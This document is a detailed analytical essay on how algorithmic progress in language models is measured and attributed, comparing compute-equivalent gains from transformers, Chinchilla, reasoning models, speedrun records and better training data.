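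Diverging lines also make the definition ambiguous, as Davidson and colleagues pointed out. A researcher can ask how much compute the new method saves in matching the old one, or how much extra the old method needs to match the new one. In the example above, the new method needs a quarter of the compute to match an old model trained with 10²¹ operations, a gain of 4. But the old method needs about 5.7 times as much compute to match a new model trained with 10²¹ operations. Both answers are correct, so a published gain means little without the level of compute and the direction of the comparison. The gain also depends on the reference algorithm, and gains measured separately don't always multiply when researchers combine the ideas.

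### Residual estimates

Most published figures for yearly progress come from a different method. Researchers collect data on many existing models, estimate how performance depends on compute, and attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way. The method needs no expensive training runs and can include thousands of small improvements that nobody has listed. But it can't show which idea produced the gain, and the share attributed to algorithms includes every other influence, such as better data.

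Ho and colleagues used this approach to estimate that algorithms improved 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Their equation treats each model as if it had more parameters and data than it did, by a factor that grows exponentially with its publication date. They take the growth rate that best fits the data as the rate of algorithmic progress. Later work, including Gundlach and colleagues' paper, often quotes the 22,000-fold figure for 2012 to 2023 instead, which is the span of the full dataset.

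Ho and his co-authors extrapolated the gain of 22,000 from the rate of improvement. They never observed a gain that large, or even one of 10,000, between any two models. Small changes in the rate have enormous effects over nine years. In their preferred equation, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, halving every 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400, while halving every 4.5 months gives about 17 million and every 14.3 months about 190. The published 22,000 comes from pooling ten versions of the equation.

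Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of whether researchers can substitute for compute, has raised a more basic objection. As Epoch AI explains it, the equation assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. Some clearly have better software than others, and if software quality is related to how much compute a laboratory has, the estimate will be wrong.

Estimates of the gain from software can be too low or too high when software quality varies with a laboratory's compute. Suppose ten times the compute really adds 10 points to a test score. Over one year, laboratories increase their compute tenfold and their scores rise by 15 points. Compute accounts for 10 of those points and better software for the other 5, which are equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(5/10), or about 3.2. But suppose the laboratories with the most compute also have the best software,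 so that those with ten times the compute score 12 points higher in any given year. A statistician comparing laboratories within a year would credit compute with 12 of the 15 points and software with 3, and estimate a gain of 10^(3/12), or about 1.8. If the laboratories with less compute have the better software, the difference might be only 8 points, which would leave 7 for software and give an estimate of 10^(7/8), or about 7.5.

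The bias can therefore go either way. Epoch AI reports that, after correcting for it, progress could turn out to be up to nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated. We could then draw few firm conclusions about the size of the total.

Errors in outsiders' estimates of compute also end up in the remainder. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to McCandlish, most of the models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, and many took far less. If an outsider assumes four times a model's true compute, their estimate of the software's contribution will be too low by a factor of four.

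Anson Ho, first author on the 22,000-fold estimate, reviewed this literature for Epoch AI in 2026. Most published estimates ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, with a few far higher. His own best guess, which included improvements made after the initial training, was about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He warned that this guess might change from day to day. Over six years, a yearly factor of 2 compounds to 64, a factor of 10 to a million, and a factor of 50 to more than 15 billion. The direction of progress is clear, but an interval this wide is consistent with almost any account of how many ideas produced it.

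### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, often on maths and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This is one of the most important recent ideas for training language models, and it is brief enough to count as an insight. In 2025 Ho and Berg estimated the idea's compute-equivalent gain at about 10, close to the 7.2 (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 45.7) that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer.

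Later evidence makes it doubtful that one number can describe the idea. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss after pretraining, their initial training on text. But on an index combining many benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the same data, adds that OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, scored 142.5. GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than any of them, scored 137.

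Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough way to convert points into compute. If GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute, its 10 extra points correspond to a tenfold increase, and o3's 22 extra points correspond to a factor of 10^2.2, or about 160. o1's gain would be a factor of about 35. If GPT-4.5 took only five times as much compute, o3's factor drops to about 34. OpenAI hasn't published the real ratio, and the models differed in other ways, so these figures are too uncertain to replace the estimate of 10. But they show how heavily the answer depends on that ratio and on which reasoning model is used to measure the idea.

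To draw a proper curve, researchers would have to apply the same reinforcement learning to base models of several sizes, then find how large an ordinary model must be to match each one. Laboratories publish very little of the data this requires. Epoch AI says there isn't enough public data on compute used after pretraining even to estimate how fast it has grown.

Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the gain depends on both the size of the base model and the amount of further training. The gain is unlikely to be the same at every model size. If Ho is right that such training would have been wasted on GPT-2, the gain at that size was a factor of about 1, meaning almost no improvement.

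Reasoning models also use more compute every time they answer. Davidson and colleagues recorded this extra compute separately. Prompting a model to think step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, but each answer took about ten times as much compute. The gain is probably the relevant figure for someone who wants to know what a model can do, but it could badly mislead someone who uses the model to answer millions of questions.

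The best public substitute for a curve tracks models over time instead of across sizes. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base versions predicted text equally well, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year. About half the progress therefore came from something other than better pretraining, which fits the view that the gain from reasoning kept growing after its discovery. The study can't separate reinforcement learning from other late-stage methods, and Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

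### Gains that don't appear in the ratio

Compute-equivalent gain compares successful training runs, so it misses improvements in stability, even though Amodei listed stability among the things necessary for scaling. If half the runs with an old method fail just before they finish, and a small change to the arithmetic prevents this, the change halves the expected compute needed to get a finished model. But a researcher who compares only finished models will measure a gain of 1, meaning no improvement. If the old method always fails above a certain size, there are no finished runs above that size to compare with.

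Ho and colleagues noted that transformers may handle long texts better than earlier networks did, so tests on passages of more than a thousand tokens might show a larger gain. Their estimate of 7.2 didn't control for text length. A reviewer who cares whether a model can follow a whole book could reasonably consider that figure too low.

The measure can't be used when the old method can't do the task at any scale. A language model that only produces text can't run a program or browse the web, however much compute goes into training it. Connecting it to software that does these things makes new tasks possible, but no text-only model of any size can serve as a comparison. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two versions of such software instead. That is sensible, but it measures the gain from a better version and leaves out the gain from having the idea at all. Supporters of the few-insights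 view can fairly object that some of the ideas they consider deepest have no score.

A very large gain may not be evidence for their view either, because it can result from an excellent new method or from an old one that extra compute barely helps. The gain is also a poor measure of breadth, since learning to use a calculator helps a model only with arithmetic, while five times the compute tends to improve it at nearly everything.

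### Choosing a yardstick

The same change can look enormous or modest depending on the test. Google fine-tuned its PaLM model on carefully cleaned mathematical and scientific texts to make a version called Minerva. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from this one change on four tests:

| Test | Estimated gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| MATH, a set of hard maths problems | 1,700 |
| OCWCourses, from university science courses | 67 |
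| GSM8k, a set of easier maths word problems | 5 |
| The science and maths part of MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 5 |

They called some of these estimates implausibly high and blamed the assumption that scores rise evenly with each tenfold increase in compute. Researchers also have an incentive to report the benchmarks on which their method does best. This will tend to exaggerate the gains from individual ideas and so favour Yudkowsky's side.

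Loss avoids some of these problems because it falls smoothly as compute grows and applies to both small and large models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that all developers use perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss, as a common metric. He wanted it mainly for safety standards that would limit how capable models could become before people understood them better, but it would also help anyone measuring the gain from an idea.

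The proposal came with data on 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from the company's own files. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The faster fall could reflect a large new idea, many small ones or simply more compute. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same data plotted against training compute instead of dates. Without that graph, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a compute-equivalent gain.

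Comparing companies is harder still, because loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Recent models have trained more heavily on code, which might make them look better than they are on OpenAI's test, but Ivanov got much the same results from web pages, code and other material. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Pachocki acknowledged that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. This matters because a fall from 2.5 to 2.3 removes a third of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 1.9, but only 8 per cent if it is zero.

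Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied for the company on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss alone would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan's objection means that loss is a much better measure of the gain from a new architecture than of the gain from a new way of training models to reason, which would be about 1 if measured by loss.

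An index that combines many benchmarks reflects reasoning ability, and no single unusual test can dominate it. Epoch AI has used its index to separate the contribution of compute from that of better software. But companies can train models specifically for popular benchmarks, raising the models' scores more than their general usefulness.

Index scores and loss also date progress differently. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, and then improved quickly. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index, which covers all companies, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Someone using loss to look for large ideas would therefore find little at OpenAI in the same years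 where someone using the index would start looking.

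## Few large gains or many small ones: what has been measured

Based on their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of a decade's progress in language models to two ideas. But a public contest to train a small model quickly has advanced mostly in small steps, and Anthropic's chief executive describes progress inside the leading laboratories similarly. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different reference algorithms and very different amounts of compute.

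### Taking a transformer apart

To find out which ideas produced Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They measured each component's gain at a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every altered version reached.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
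| AdamW, a method for adjusting the parameters | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler method | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, which tells the network where each token is | The 2017 transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a rule for how units respond to their inputs | GeLU, an earlier rule | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simplified way of rescaling signals | LayerNorm, the usual way | 1.09 |
| A learning rate that falls along a cosine curve | Two other schedules | Under 1.05 |

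None of these changes doubled efficiency. Gundlach and his co-authors didn't test mixture-of-experts models, which are hard to build at this size, but they estimated from earlier papers that using such models improves efficiency by a factor of at most about 2. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

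The small gains also shrink when combined. Multiplying the individual gains gives a prediction that a transformer with modern components should be 3.55 times as efficient as a "retro" one with four of them reverted, but the measured figure was 1.33. Compared with an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9. Dividing out the refinements leaves a gain of about 6 times for the transformer itself, whether predicted or measured, so nearly all the shortfall is in the refinements.

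Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because the parts around it no longer fit. If model components behave the same way, reverting one measures the misfit as well as the component's own value, and multiplying published gains overstates what many small ideas achieved together. The size of the overlap is less certain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, whereas the gain measured from individual training runs is 2.7, much closer to the prediction. Using individual runs also lowers the gain over the LSTM from 7.9 to 5.9.

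### Finding the missing gains at larger scale

Other papers suggested gains of about 2x from mixture-of-experts, 3x from better datasets and 1.6x from better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9x gives about 76x, but the 22,000x gain to be explained is about 290 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the rest in ideas whose value grows with compute. They trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the same formula to each design:

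L = 1.9 + A / C^α

L is the loss, C is the training compute and 1.9 is the estimated lowest loss any model could reach on this text. A and α are constants that differ between designs. The exponent α, which sets how fast loss falls, was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 14 per cent of the LSTM's loss above 1.9, compared with about 19 per cent for both transformers. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer made the curve much steeper, and later refinements to the transformer barely changed the slope.

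They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a 2023 training budget:

| Source of the gain | Gain by 2023 | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Following Chinchilla's advice instead of Kaplan and colleagues' | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the Chinchilla figure by assuming that DeepMind's formula for loss was correct, then working out how much compute a developer would waste by dividing it between parameters and data as the 2020 paper recommended. Their equation gives a gain of only about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ operations, which helps explain why nobody corrected the advice sooner. Chinchilla is also an odd item on a list of deep insights, because its gain comes from correcting a two-year-old mistake.

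The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. The gap could come from better data or tokenisation, errors in the fitted curves, or many small untested innovations. Even if small innovations explain all of it, the transformer and Chinchilla together would still account for 72 per cent of the gain on a log scale, and the transformer alone for 59 per cent.

These results are the best quantitative evidence for the few-insights view, but they don't show that the transformer would have achieved much without more compute. Its gain was a factor of about 6 in the small experiments and 352 at the 2023 compute budget, so most of the gain came from the transformer and added compute together and can't be credited to the idea alone.

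### The same models with and without progress

An idea that gains value with scale can also look like a steady stream of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a laboratory that trains a mixture-of-experts transformer of the same design every year, using more compute each time. Its algorithms appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against dense transformers, because the gain over dense transformers is always a factor of 2.

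The 63 per cent comes from the difference in slope. If the laboratory's compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the fitted exponents imply that its advantage over an LSTM grows each year by a factor of 3.5^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 1.63. An LSTM would need a larger multiple of the laboratory's compute each year to keep up, even though nobody at the laboratory has had a new idea since the first year.

A smooth rise in efficiency over a decade would fit Hanson's view that progress comes from many small innovations, but it could also come from a single idea and a growing budget.

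It is less clear that Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 contains this error. A reader commenting on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, pointed out that Ho and colleagues' data include models trained at different times with similar amounts of compute. If the later models were no better, the method should have found no progress. That is right in principle, but the reader conceded that compute rises so closely with time in the data that the results are very noisy.

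### How firm is the 3,360?

The largest transformer in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the 2023 figure requires extending the curves by a factor of about 65,000. Over that range, small errors in slope lead to large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25 per cent in each direction, keeping the curves' values at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

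The division of credit varies much less. If the other two factors stay the same, the transformer's gain ranges from about 50-fold to 3,700-fold, but its share of the total on a log scale ranges only from 63 to 78 per cent.

The same pattern holds across versions of the study. The total varies widely, but the combined share of the transformer and Chinchilla barely changes. The total is 6,930 in Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and 3,360 in the latest text. According to Forethought, the November 2025 preprint extrapolated to 2025 instead of 2023 and had a total of 21,400. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, put the combined share at 91 per cent when summarising the preprint, and it is 88 per cent in the latest text.

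The LSTM comparison is a weaker point, and the size of the largest gain depends on it. Gundlach and colleagues treated the LSTM fairly in several respects. For example, they dropped a standard 2017 setting after finding that an LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without it and 6.5 with it. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Researchers also long believed that SGD was much worse than newer methods for training transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with better settings. If similar settings exist for large LSTMs, the estimate of 352 for the largest gain is too high. On the other hand, the training passages were all only 128 tokens long, so the estimate leaves out any advantage transformers have on long texts.

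Mixture-of-experts may also be one of the large ideas. Forethought cites two later studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts over dense models grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations, and the other a twentyfold gain at only 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, and they include design improvements from after 2023. But replacing the 2 in Gundlach and colleagues' total with 7 would raise the total to nearly 12,000, give mixture-of-experts about a fifth of the credit, and cut the transformer's share to 63 per cent. Progress would then depend on three large ideas instead of two, which is still far from Hanson's picture.

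### Compute multipliers inside the laboratories

People who run laboratories describe progress as more like a steady accumulation. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025), Anthropic's chief executive calls an idea that makes training cheaper a "compute multiplier". He wrote that every leading company regularly discovers many of these, frequently small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes ones of about 2x, and every once in a while one of about 10x. He guessed that together they were making training about 4 times as efficient each year.

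This account is usually quoted as evidence for many small gains, but the sizes fit either view. Four small multipliers and one medium one make 1.2⁴ × 2, or about 4.1, which is a full year's progress at Amodei's rate. Three very large ones make 1,000, or five years' progress. Which view the account supports depends on how often the very large gains occur, and Amodei says only "every once in a while". He also published no list, so outsiders can't check whether the multipliers overlap as the transformer's refinements did.

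Amodei described DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose low training cost had startled people, in the same way. He praised its engineering but called it an expected point on a curve of falling costs rather than a unique breakthrough. As the head of a competitor, he had some reason to say so. More importantly, his description of frequent small gains leaves out the most important new idea of 2024, reinforcement learning for reasoning, which he put in a separate category of "shifting the paradigm".

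### What the nanoGPT speedrun shows

The best public record of small improvements is the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest whose rules and results appear in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024). Contestants try to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They must all use the same text, so a faster time has to come from better methods or software. The contest began in May 2024 with a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters and took 45 minutes to train. By late October 2025, contestants had broken the record 40 times and reduced the time to 2.345 minutes.

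Dividing each record time by the next gives the gain from each step. The organisers changed the timing rules after record 21, so the calculation for record 22 starts from their re-timed version. The gains multiply to 19.7 and are distributed as follows:

| Records | Combined gain | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Largest one | 1.47 | 13% |
| Five largest | 5.0 | 54% |
| Ten largest | 8.8 | 73% |
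| Most recent 20 (records 22 to 41) | 1.29 | 8% |
| All 40 | 19.7 | 100% |

An eighth of the records produced more than half of the progress, but no record comes close to the transformer's 72 per cent share of Gundlach and colleagues' total. If all 40 gains had been equal, each would have been about 1.08.

Records don't correspond one-to-one with ideas. The largest record combined four changes, including a new rule for how units respond and a different way of setting the network's starting values. If the four contributed equally, each gave a gain of only 1.10. Record 3 introduced Muon, a new method for turning each correction into changes to the parameters, and records 4 and 6 improved it. Merging these three records gives a gain of 1.63, which would make Muon the largest entry, with 16 per cent of the total. As with the Median Group's list, the results depend on how changes are grouped into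 entries, but for the speedrun the size of each gain is known.

The later records came from many small gains rather than a few large ones. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes with rough estimates of the time each one saved, which range from half a second to four seconds. Ten changes to the learning method saved about 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes saved about 9.

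By March 2026 the training record stood at 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement by 36 contributors. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) used an AI model to help sort all 77 records by how original the idea was. Shallow and moderate contributions, such as tuning a setting or adapting a known technique, accounted for about a 21-fold improvement. Because gains multiply, the deeper ideas added only about a 1.5-fold improvement. One record came partly from a discovery that would hardly count as an insight. An AI system found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months.

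Yudkowsky's supporters can reasonably reply that much of this was copying. In METR's breakdown, techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7 to the speedup, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6. METR graded how original each contribution was as a step in the contest. Record 12, for example, cut the time by 30 per cent with a switch to FlexAttention, a new software library. METR counted this as relatively shallow, though it noted that the library itself is sophisticated. The first 20 records included only one invention, Muon, because contestants were mostly catching up with published research. A third of the later records were inventions.

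The later stretch is therefore a better test of how new ideas arrive, and its gains look even. In a separate analysis published in July, METR (2026) found that the average proportional gain per record had stayed steady since January 2025. The record times show the same pattern, with an average gain of about 1.3 per cent for records 22 to 41 and 1.4 per cent for the next 36. METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that a 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work. At that rate, doubling the speed would take about 1,100 hours, or roughly seven months for one person working full time.

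That is close to what Hanson would predict, but METR chose the speedrun partly because its progress was regular, which makes the return on effort easier to measure. The contest also rules out changes that would produce a large jump. Contestants train a small model on fixed data for a few minutes, so an idea that helps only at a thousand times the compute would never set a record.

### Does the speedrun carry over to larger models?

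Gundlach drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same contest. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), he estimated that methods for training models of GPT-2's size had improved by about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. This is close to the rate his own experiments imply for small models, but well below Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8-fold. None of the speedrun's techniques clearly became more valuable with scale. In a parallel contest with a 350-million-parameter model, most records were again modest improvements. He took this as support for a "great-algorithms view", in which small improvements are common but don't add up to the total progress, so a few great ideas must account for the rest.

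One result in Gundlach's analysis counts against his own paper, though. His experiments predict that training should have become 2.85 times as efficient from 2019 to 2023, while the speedrun's average rate implies a factor of 6.8 over the same period. Some of the difference may come from tricks that work only in the contest, but he thought his team had probably missed some innovations. If small ideas added another factor of 2.4 every four years, their share of the total would be much larger than 12 per cent.

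The contest's organisers tested whether the gains carry over to larger models. They scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 model on a common-sense reasoning test for $233, compared with $576 for the standard method. The standard method therefore cost about 2.5 times as much. At the original size, the same version was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline, so most of the gain survived a twelvefold increase in model size. Chinese developers have used Muon in two even larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

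### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes doubts that there have been anywhere near enough small gains to support Amodei's figure. He grants that the transformer was important and that using it well took the Chinchilla correction. He estimates that all other improvements to the core learning method have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for everything they left out.

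He puts the rest of what people call algorithmic progress into four other categories. One is innovations that let models handle much longer texts, which he considers very important but can't quantify. Another is better data. A third is changes that aren't really about efficiency, such as training on human feedback, reasoning, and the use of images and software tools.

That leaves engineering, which means getting more out of particular chips. Byrnes thinks this could improve efficiency by a factor of 20 over a careless first attempt, but it can't keep compounding for years, because a chip can't be busy more than 100 per cent of the time. Much of the work only keeps efficiency from falling as companies connect more and faster chips.

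He suspects Amodei of double counting here. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity, then doubles the number of chips. The larger system is harder to coordinate, so utilisation drops to 40 per cent until engineers bring it back to 60. The engineers can fairly say they made training 1.5 times as efficient. But the company's usable compute has only doubled since the start, so anyone who multiplies the doubling by 1.5 will wrongly report a threefold gain.

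Published figures support Byrnes on this point. A commenter collected utilisation rates for large training projects and found 30 per cent in 2019, 46 per cent for Google's PaLM in 2022, and about 40 per cent for Meta's Llama models in 2024 and 2025. If engineering had produced an independent, compounding gain in utilisation, these rates should have risen much more.

Byrnes's case against the 4-fold rate itself is less convincing. He reads Amodei as claiming at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, but Amodei said only that the rate was about 4-fold a year in early 2025, and that his team had estimated 1.68-fold in 2020. If the yearly rate climbed steadily from 1.68 to 4 over seven years, the total gain would be about 800-fold. Byrnes considers such a speed-up unlikely because the easiest improvements should have come first, but the number of researchers also grew enormously, which could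 have offset that.

Commenters also objected to what Byrnes left out. One listed more than a dozen techniques from DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and a coauthor replied that these fell outside the period the paper covered. Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning counts as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it. Ho and Berg estimated a gain of about tenfold for reasoning models. Including it would roughly double Byrnes's total on a log scale, but it would hardly support the view that progress comes from many small gains, because the addition comes from one idea.

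### Nanochat's 600-fold saving

To check his categories, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI's original training run in 2019 cost about $43,000, while nanochat's costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggested that the saving might come from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), core learning methods (5), engineering (2.5) and better data (8).

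On a log scale, hardware gets 28 per cent of the credit, core methods 25, engineering 14 and data 33. Whether data, the largest factor, belongs with insights or with content is a separate dispute. Of the four, only core methods clearly fit Yudkowsky's idea of architecture, and Byrnes's factor of 5 for them combines the effects of several changes.

Byrnes presented the breakdown only as a sanity check, and it can't be much more than that, because he chose four plausible factors that multiply to 600 and many other sets would fit equally well. Gundlach, for example, estimated that the hardware cost of each operation fell about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024. If Byrnes had used 11 for that factor instead of 6, the other three would have to multiply to about 55 instead of 100. The total is solid evidence of progress, but nobody has run the experiments needed to divide it among the factors.

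Byrnes himself is interested in an older debate about whether people quickly get close to the best possible version of a new method. He cites a 2018 guess by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given 2017's hardware, data and software tools, could nearly match the state of the art within about three years. If refinements run out that fast, a team that discovered a fundamentally new kind of AI might soon use it almost as well as anyone ever could. A shortage of small gains would therefore make foom more plausible, although Byrnes calls the history of language models only weak evidence either way.

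### Where both pictures hold

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Progress from the LSTM to 2023 consists mostly of one idea and the compute that made it valuable, while progress from an early transformer over the same period consists of many modest improvements and a few medium ones. Both comparisons are accurate, and Yudkowsky's supporters can cite the first and Hanson's the second.

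The transformer's share of the gains also depends on scale. In the small experiments, where the gains multiply to 76, the transformer's factor of 6 is about 41 per cent of the total on a log scale. Adding the same estimates for data and tokenisation to the 2023 total gives the transformer 61 per cent. Smaller gains have therefore made up more of the past decade's progress for a university group with a few chips than for OpenAI, so the group's experience is closer to Hanson's view that progress comes from many small gains.

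Some small ideas may also have been necessary for the large one to produce its gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of only 1.67 for AdamW over SGD, but they found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD when the network processed more than 128 examples at a time. Large training runs process far more. Changing when the network rescales its signals may have been necessary too, because it also made training more stable.

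Estimates of how fast methods have improved within the transformer era still differ. Over seven years, Byrnes's 30 per cent a year compounds to about a 6-fold improvement, the speedrun's 1.6-fold a year to 27-fold, and Amodei's 4-fold a year, if it had held throughout, to about 16,000-fold. These figures cover different things, and Amodei's may include engineering and data. But different starting points don't explain the disagreement, because all three figures describe improvements to models that were already transformers.

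## Whether better data counts as insight or content

Estimates of progress within the transformer era often include the effect of better training text, and researchers disagree about how to classify that effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data as a third input alongside compute and algorithms, whereas Epoch AI groups data with algorithms under software. The choice affects whether the gains support Yudkowsky's view or Hanson's. Text looks like what Hanson called content, but somebody had to invent the methods developers use to select, clean and, increasingly, generate it.

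### Millidge's case for data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters attribute any progress that compute doesn't explain to algorithms, when much of it comes from better data. In his view, few new algorithms from the preceding three years had made a massive difference. The main one was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which also depended on having suitable problems.

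Millidge's clearest example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. The architectures are nearly identical, but Qwen3 is far more capable, and he attributed this almost entirely to its training data. The comparison doesn't hold compute fixed, though. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion, so a Qwen3 model took about 18 times as much compute to train as a Llama 2 model of the same size.

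Millidge also noted that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories as far as he could tell. That revenue shows how much the laboratories want such data, but not how much compute the data saves them. He admitted that without detailed evidence his case was in theory "just vibes".

Anson Ho of Epoch AI found the argument plausible partly because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, don't look different enough to explain a millionfold gain in efficiency. But he wasn't sure data could explain it either. Some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' output still found very fast progress.

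Millidge used "better" data mostly to mean data closer to the tasks people test. He compared the models' progress to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores from one generation to the next. Qwen3's training data included vast numbers of synthetic maths, coding and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2's was mostly ordinary web pages. He guessed that Llama 2 would still do better than Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008.

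If so, loss on ordinary web text could hide most of the benefit of better data. Commenting on a repost of Millidge's essay, one reader observed that Gundlach and colleagues had accounted for all but a factor of about 3 of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain, which seemed to leave little for data. But the same reader pointed out that both figures are based on loss. Better data may improve a model's answers much more than its loss. A coauthor of the Gundlach paper replied that the team had never claimed to explain capability improvements in general. The transformer can therefore account for most of the gains in loss even if most of the gains on benchmarks come from data.

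Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new text, with the same compute, to test directly whether the design or the text matters more. He expected it to be the text.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new text

Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe (architecture, training method and settings) and a public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model. They then trained combinations of recipes and collections with various amounts of compute, up to 10¹⁹ operations.

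The researchers compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Comparing the models' loss on one fixed text would have been unfair because their training text varied. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so the researchers repeated runs with different random starting points.

At 10¹⁹ operations, better text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better recipes gave 3.7. Patel and Han described this as 3.24 times more gain from data, which is easy to misread because 3.24 is one multiplier divided by the other. On a log scale, data contributed a little under twice as much as recipes, or about two-thirds of the total. That share is approximate because the two gains multiply to 44, while the combined gain that Patel and Han report is 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years.

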